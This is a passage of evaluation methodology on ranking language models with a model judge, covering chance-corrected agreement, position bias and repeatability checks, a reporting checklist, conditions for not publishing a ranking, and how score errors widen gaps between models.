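Norman and colleagues recommend five checks before anyone relies on a judge. The evaluator should correct the judge's agreement rate for chance, swap the order of the responses, repeat each judgement at least three times and test the judge on at least two different benchmarks. If the repeated judgements agree almost perfectly, the evaluator should also check that the judge's position bias is below 0.10.

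Correcting for chance can make a judge look much less impressive. Cohen's kappa makes this correction by scoring chance-level agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. On one common benchmark, 85% agreement with people corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. When a judge chooses between two reference models, guessing is right half the time, so picking the stronger one in 75% of verdicts gives a kappa of 0.5.

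A published ranking should come with:

- the exact versions and release dates of the judge, the references and the targets, and the source of the references' capabilities
- the rule for choosing saturated items, the number of solved items each pair of models shares, and the number of missing comparisons for each model
- the full prompt, the judge's settings and the parts of the transcript it saw
- how often the judge picked the stronger reference, corrected for chance, along with its position bias, flip rate and repeatability
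- the judge's sensitivity on each benchmark, including any that the evaluator dropped
- the leave-one-out error next to the error from using the mean
- each target's estimate and predictive interval from every candidate judge
- the average length of each model's transcripts, and the estimates with and without a correction for length
- any known difference in training between the targets and the references, including training on judges' verdicts
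- the targets' results on harder items, if the evaluator could run them

### When not to publish a ranking

An evaluator should not publish a ranking if any of four conditions holds. The judge's sensitivity is zero or negative on every benchmark, the leave-one-out error is no lower than the error from predicting the mean, the order of the models changes with the choice of candidate judge, or the order reverses after a reasonable correction for length.

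A target model needs support from results on harder items before it enters a ranking if it differs in kind from all the references, or if its developer trained it on the verdicts of a language-model judge. This holds even when the other checks look good. If the evaluator can't run the model on harder items, it is better to leave it out and say why.

Sometimes only part of a ranking is unreliable. If each model's estimated score is typically off by 0.5 units and the errors are independent, the estimated gap between two models is typically off by about 0.7 units. Two models 0.3 units apart should therefore count as tied, even when the larger gaps in the same ranking are clear enough to publish.
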